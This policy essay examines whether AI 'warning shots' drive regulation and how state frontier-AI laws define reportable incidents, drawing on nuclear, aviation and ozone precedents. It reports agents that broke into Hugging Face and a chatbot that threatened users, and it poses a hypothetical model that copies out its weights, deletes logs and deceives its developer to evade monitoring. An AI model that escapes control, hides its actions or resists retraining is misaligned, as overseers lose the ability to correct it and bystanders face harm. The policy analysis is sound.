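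One explanation for this difference is the nationality of the victims. People in Sweden and Germany were bystanders to a reactor in another country, and their governments could protect them only by agreement with Moscow. The other is that the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had lawyers and nuclear experts, and counted the Soviet Union as a member. As with the ozone treaty a year later, much of the preparation was done before the public became alarmed. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, produced only a non-binding plan. Fukushima did less damage abroad, but there was also less left to agree on because the two treaties were already in force.

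Even the treaties that followed the Chernobyl disaster dealt with how governments should respond to an accident and didn't require anyone to build safer reactors. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

AI regulators could ban a technology they should allow, or allow one they should ban, if they misjudge the chance of a disaster. *Dark Speculation* (2025) defines a "red line event" as one whose expected value would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI, and discusses what happens if the regulator greatly overestimates that value. For example, suppose a failure would kill ten million people, and a regulator will ban any technology expected to kill more than 1,000 people a year. If the true chance of the failure is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year and the regulator should allow the technology. If he thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, he will calculate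 a toll of 10,000 and ban it. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and he thinks it is 1 in 100,000, he will allow a technology he should have banned.

Experience would take a long time to reveal his mistake. Ten years without a disaster would be 99% likely if the annual chance were 1 in 1,000, and 99.99% likely if it were 1 in 100,000. A quiet decade would therefore barely help him choose between the two estimates. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* similarly calls an absence of incidents weak evidence that countries can safely relax limits on AI. The two mistakes also have different consequences. A government can't reverse a permanent loss of control but can lift an unnecessary ban, although people may die for lack of what the technology would have provided, as Peltzman argued about drugs.

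### The case that shocks are wasted

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that even thousands of deaths could fail as a warning. They imagine an AI system that runs machines in intensive care units and kills patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. On this view, people recognise a warning only if they already know what it would mean, so campaigners have to explain the danger in advance.

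Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that any AI disaster that leaves survivors will come from a system weaker than superintelligence (AI more capable than any human), so people will draw lessons about weak systems. They expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, not to make clumsy mistakes that people could survive and learn from. If a terrorist tricks a weaker model into helping with a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the model was too stupid to notice the trick and that the answer is a smarter one.

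Yudkowsky and Soares also think that humanity handles shocks badly. Before COVID-19, some experts had warned that a laboratory studying dangerous viruses might let one escape. The pandemic might have begun that way, and even the possibility seems a good reason to ban experiments that make viruses deadlier. Yet such research continued largely unrestricted. They object that it imposes risk on "many, many bystanders who did not sign up to have their lives risked".

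Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a small disaster can lead to a drastic response against something else. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the September 11 attacks, but the United States went on to overthrow the largely unconnected government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI accident might likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians were ready to use the accident for that purpose. Birkland makes the same point about focusing events, and it means that Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism depends on what campaigners do before an accident.

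The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that near misses are also open to interpretation, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. It could not carry out the threats, so people treated them as a joke and Microsoft adjusted the software. Each time a fault does no harm, people become more willing to tolerate it, a pattern engineers call normalisation of deviance.

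In one formal model, companies have another reason not to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner takes nearly everything but a disaster hurts all the competitors. In a simplified version, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. Whoever wins, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that reduces each company's payoff by 200. The winner can expect 80 and the loser −20, so winning is better by 100. Suppose a warning shot then convinces everyone that the disaster would reduce each payoff by 600. The winner can expect 40 and the loser −60, so winning is still better by 100, because the disaster hurts both equally.

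The warning can even speed up the race. If a company believes that its own system carries a 5% risk of disaster and its rival's carries 10%, an increase in the feared harm from 200 to 600 raises the advantage of winning from 110 to 130. In the model, a shock slows the race only if it changes the payoffs, for example by leading governments to hold the company responsible for the damage. This gives reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves, but leaves open whether voters and legislators will restrain them.

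### The case that smaller failures help

The optimists answer that governments rarely act against abstract dangers, so a visible failure makes them more willing to listen. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses and mandatory oversight may become politically possible only after a concrete incident. It also gives reasons to expect failures that people survive. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects to lose its goals in the next round of training might make a desperate, clumsy attempt to take control. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, and might overestimate their abilities. The essay accepts that the response to such a failure could be good or bad, and concludes that preparing for it is worthwhile.

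*Warning shots* argues that people don't have to die before politicians act on AI. It argues that politicians could wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before acting because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so once they understand this, they should treat the risk like a possible war. The essay points out that governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons before seeing one explode. But they responded by building the weapons, which is closer to a race than to restraint.

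Another argument is that laws about ordinary harms gradually build up agencies, legal liability and expertise that later help against larger ones. The older cases give this some support. The drug law that followed the elixir deaths later let Frances Kelsey keep thalidomide off the American market. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up an inspection body, which became a model for the international one that operators founded after Chernobyl.

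### Which side does the AI record favour?

Through the first half of 2026, dangerous uses of AI seemed to draw little official reaction. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful intrusions. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. In a related intrusion at a Mexican water utility, Claude identified the systems that control physical equipment as a valuable target, although the attackers had not set out to reach them.

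The reaction was much stronger after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. On August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in Sam Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. The Mexican attacks had harmed far more people, all of them bystanders, so the number and innocence of the victims can't explain the difference. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the Hugging Face case got attention because the AI companies stressed its importance, whereas less-known security firms had described the Mexican attacks. It probably also mattered that the Hugging Face intrusion had no human attacker and that Mexicans don't vote for American officials.

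The companies' role in publicising such incidents is also a problem. Lawfare argued that OpenAI's account of the intrusion doubled as an advertisement, because it described models so capable that they had broken out. A reader could conclude that the models were dangerous or that her company should buy them.

Politicians have also responded to warnings about AI before anyone was harmed. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher said publicly that AI might escape human control, and lawmakers called for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI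 'superintelligence'*). This is evidence that politicians can take the danger seriously before a disaster, but a bill is a much weaker response than a law, and many bills to protect children have stalled in the same Congress.

The executive branch has gone further. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration came to office opposed to AI rules but changed course after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. In June 2026, although nobody had been hurt, the administration put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version with more safeguards, after Amazon found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face incident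 might not lead to regulation by itself, but that regulators had now had several such moments. If he is right, the pessimists are wrong to judge each shock separately.

The most recent warning led to a rush for better defences. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency urged everyone to move faster to newer encryption, and eight large technology companies backed the call. In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models.

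This event met several of the eight criteria. It was timely and surprising, people plainly attributed it to AI, and the replacement standards already existed. But the public mainly demanded stronger encryption, not slower AI development. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that investors reacted in the same way, with Bitcoin plunging and shares in cybersecurity companies soaring. It adds that contradictory warnings had left even experts unsure how serious the threat was, much as officials had confused the public at Three Mile Island. New encryption is the right remedy for weak encryption, but it does nothing about a model that could find the next weakness or do something worse.

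### Do laws on ordinary harms reach the larger ones?

Lawyers have already used one legal argument, public nuisance, first against ordinary AI harms and then against a larger one. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of Adam Raine and a shooting at Florida State University, among other harms. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the ten counts. Five months later, California also accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, by losing control of its agents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

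California's attorney general also had some experience with AI issues. In 2025 his office issued two legal advisories on AI, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws and wrote to OpenAI about the safety of young users. His website describes some of this work. Public nuisance law is far older than AI, so California might have used it without Florida's example. Neither state has won yet.

Campaigners can also attach stronger safeguards to a popular cause. In October 2025, campaigners in California proposed a ballot measure that would have kept chatbots with certain dangerous capabilities away from children. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes that the measure also included independent safety audits, which legislators had removed from SB 53, the state's law on frontier models. Such audits would give the state experience in inspecting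 AI companies, but checking whether a chatbot flirts with children reveals little about whether it could help someone make a virus.

Attention to lesser harms might also distract from larger ones. Some critics worry about the reverse. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that talk of extinction distracts people from damage they can already observe. Little evidence supports either claim. Some of the states that sued OpenAI over harm to teenagers asked in the same cases for limits on self-improving models, and Congress has debated children's safety and superintelligence in the same months. Legislators have limited time, but voters who distrust AI companies for one reason seem ready to distrust them for another.

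A more serious problem is that officials have mostly regulated AI where the public encounters it, through chatbot laws and local limits on data centres. Neither affects a model that a company is still testing, so a company could obey every chatbot law in the United States and still lose control of a model before any customer had used it. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation doesn't cover models that companies use internally and is therefore "fundamentally limited". *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy institute IAPS, likewise recommends that governments regulate this internal use.

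## Can laws respond to failures that have not yet hurt anyone?

Three American states have passed laws to prevent AI disasters that haven't happened yet: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They partly address Wallich's objection about internal models, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use only internally. But the laws mostly require companies to describe their own precautions, and a company usually doesn't have to report a failure that hasn't injured anyone.

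### From a veto to three laws

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to include a means of shutting them down, submit to outside audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a disaster, but he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. He appointed a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report.

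*SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the bill's supporters and opponents. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. Two technology trade groups opposed it outright. To win over opponents, legislators removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

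New York's legislature passed a tougher bill that would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul wanted wording closer to California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate, after which legislators got some of what she had cut restored. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027.

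Illinois followed in July 2026 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, became the first state to require independent audits, a requirement California had dropped. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, told the Daily Herald that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards instead of bans. He was right about the safeguards but didn't mention how long they took. Congress passed its first general law on vehicle safety in 1966, decades after cars had begun killing pedestrians in large numbers.

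No other state has gone as far. Brennen reports that a handful considered similar bills in the first half of 2026, but that Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection. Federal opposition is one likely reason, since Trump's executive order spared state laws on child safety and data centres but not those on frontier models. A fourth state would also gain less by acting, because anyone can read a safety plan that OpenAI publishes for California. California's chatbot law, by contrast, doesn't protect children in other states.

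Having a victim seems to have affected how widely laws spread more than how soon the first one passed. Wiener introduced SB 1047, a frontier-model bill, in the month Sewell Setzer died, and Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier-model law, two weeks before he signed the companion-chatbot law that Setzer's mother had campaigned for. But in the first half of 2026, 14 states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, while only Illinois's legislature passed a full frontier-model law.

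The frontier laws are also weaker than the revised rule would predict for a risk imposed on nearly everyone. The strictest proposals in California and New York would have restricted the product, but neither got past the governor, and supporters had no victim's family who could answer the companies' complaints about cost.

### What must happen before a company reports?

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, but every developer of such a model must report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's definition, which covers four kinds of event. New York adopted it word for word in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing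 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that Illinois adopted much the same definition.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm from an event of the kind that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property |
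| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Under these laws, a developer that lost its weights to a foreign government would not have to file an incident report if nobody was hurt.

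Under the definition, deception is the only failure that counts even if it harms no one. No other near miss counts, including a loss of control that an engineer stops before it causes harm.

This also weakens the rule for emergencies. California normally gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three require a company to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, however, this rule covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. If a model is out of control and likely to kill someone tomorrow, but has hurt nobody and deceived nobody, the 24-hour rule does not apply yet. A sensible company would alert the authorities anyway, but the law should not depend on that.

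Legislators adopted the narrow wording as a concession. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was considering a version of the bill that covered any theft of model weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and deception whether or not it raised the risk of catastrophe. By September, legislators had limited several categories to events that caused actual harm.

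New York's original bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was broader still. It covered escaped weights, failed safety controls and a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Legislators later accepted California's definition but kept their own deadline. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), companies have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have good reason to believe it has occurred. New York therefore gets reports faster than California, but on about the same narrow set of events.

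The European Union's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by its results. The incident must directly or indirectly cause a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay". A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

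A voluntary code that helps companies comply with the Act seems to go further. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. Its examples of a breach include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, with no mention of injury. But the Act's definitions override the code's if they conflict, so a company could argue that such copying is not a serious incident if it hurts no one. The code also defines near misses, but calls for data on them only when they help explain a serious incident.

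### An escape that hurts nobody

Suppose a company is testing a new model internally. The model finds a security flaw, copies its weights to a rented server and runs there for nine hours until an engineer notices and shuts it down. Nobody gets hurt, and the only cost is $400 for the server. In a worse version, the model also deletes the log entries that would have revealed the copying.

| Text | Must the company report the escape? | And if the model deleted the logs? | Deadline |
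|---|---|---|---|
| California, July 2025 draft | Yes | Yes | 15 days |
| California, final law | No | Probably | 15 days |
| New York, original bill | Yes, if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | The same, with stronger evidence | 72 hours |
| New York, final law | No | Probably | 72 hours |
| Illinois | No | Probably | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Probably not | Without undue delay |
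| EU code | Yes, unless the Act's definition overrides it | The same | 5 days |

The answers in the third column are uncertain because the company is the first to judge whether the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and it has an obvious reason to decide that the deception didn't.

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents injured no one, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. OpenAI's duty to report the intrusion to the state may therefore have depended on whether the agents had deceived the company. The main claims in California's lawsuit over the attack don't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident.

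### How pilots report their mistakes

American aviation has collected reports of near misses for 50 years, but it took a crash to get the system started. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and survived. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

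The FAA first tried to collect such reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA took over what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call with questions before they remove the person's name. They then warn airlines and the FAA about the hazard. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional, involved no accident or crime, was reported within ten days and was the pilot's first in five years.

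*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines aviation and eight other American industries for lessons that could apply to AI. Wei and Heim argue that learning from mistakes and punishing them usually require separate systems, because people won't volunteer information that may get them fined. They suggest a voluntary system like aviation's for companies and their staff, and a separate channel for the public to report harm, which could prompt an official audit.

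Wei and Heim also recommend asking many kinds of people to report incidents. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA, through one main source and at least ten smaller ones. Knowledge of AI failures is similarly spread among developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users.

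The state laws mix the two purposes that Wei and Heim would separate. In New York, a single office receives reports and enforces the law, and in Illinois the reports go to the attorney general, who can sue. The states keep reports out of public records, which helps, but their reporting rules offer no leniency to a company that voluntarily reports a near miss. Still, removing penalties altogether would be a mistake, because a company may profit from the shortcut that nearly caused a disaster, while a pilot who makes an error risks her own life and has a strong reason to want it fixed. Aviation excludes deliberate violations and accidents from leniency, which is a reasonable model for AI.

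### The ozone treaty

Governments have occasionally restricted a product before most of its expected harm occurred. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The main danger to people was skin cancer decades later, and no doctor could have identified a patient whom CFCs had harmed. The United States still banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

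In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut production of CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, before researchers had proved that CFCs were responsible, governments agreed in Montreal to halve consumption by the end of the century. Stronger evidence followed, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

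Several conditions made this easier than restricting AI. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, expecting to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and let members tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. American officials had estimated that preventing skin cancer was worth far more than the cuts would cost.

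AI shares the first of these conditions, since few companies can train a frontier model. But those companies have no substitute to sell, and governments see the most capable models, unlike CFCs, as a source of military and economic power. Any country could also check the measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole. A near miss inside an AI laboratory could prompt a similar response only if outsiders learned of it, which is why the narrow reporting definitions matter so much.

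### Should lawmakers wait for evidence?

The case for waiting is that a rule written before anyone understands a danger may restrict the wrong thing. While California's legislature was considering SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little, because there is no past data to check them against. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors say that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt policies that commit them heavily.

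Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Some harms are hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and his colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path* had industry ties the article did not disclose.

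The comparison with tobacco is a reason to be suspicious of today's sceptics, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that cigarettes killed people, and the industry was disputing it. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes.

Casper and colleagues give a better reply by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what a company may do with its models, from process regulation, which governs how it does its work, for instance by requiring documentation and reporting. A lack of evidence is a reason to hesitate over substantive rules, but also a reason to adopt process rules that would produce the evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors also favour incident reporting, although they don't say what regulators should do about it. The two camps therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

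SB 53 is almost entirely process regulation, so it should satisfy both. But legislators limited most incident reports to events that had already injured someone, which removed much of the evidence Newsom had asked for in his veto.

### Companies that ask for rules

Some of the strongest calls for restrictions in 2026 came from inside the industry. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

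In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Unlike the state laws, his plan would restrict development itself before anything had gone wrong.

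David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The charge partly fits the state laws. OpenAI endorsed their shared template as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and a large company may well prefer one modest rule to 50 different ones. But the laws mostly burden developers with revenue above $500 million, so they do little to keep small competitors out.

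Amodei's waiting period would probably hurt the leading companies most, since rivals could catch up while they waited. A government power to block training could instead favor established laboratories, which have lawyers, safety staff and contacts in Washington. A start-up without them might struggle to convince officials that its model was safe to train.
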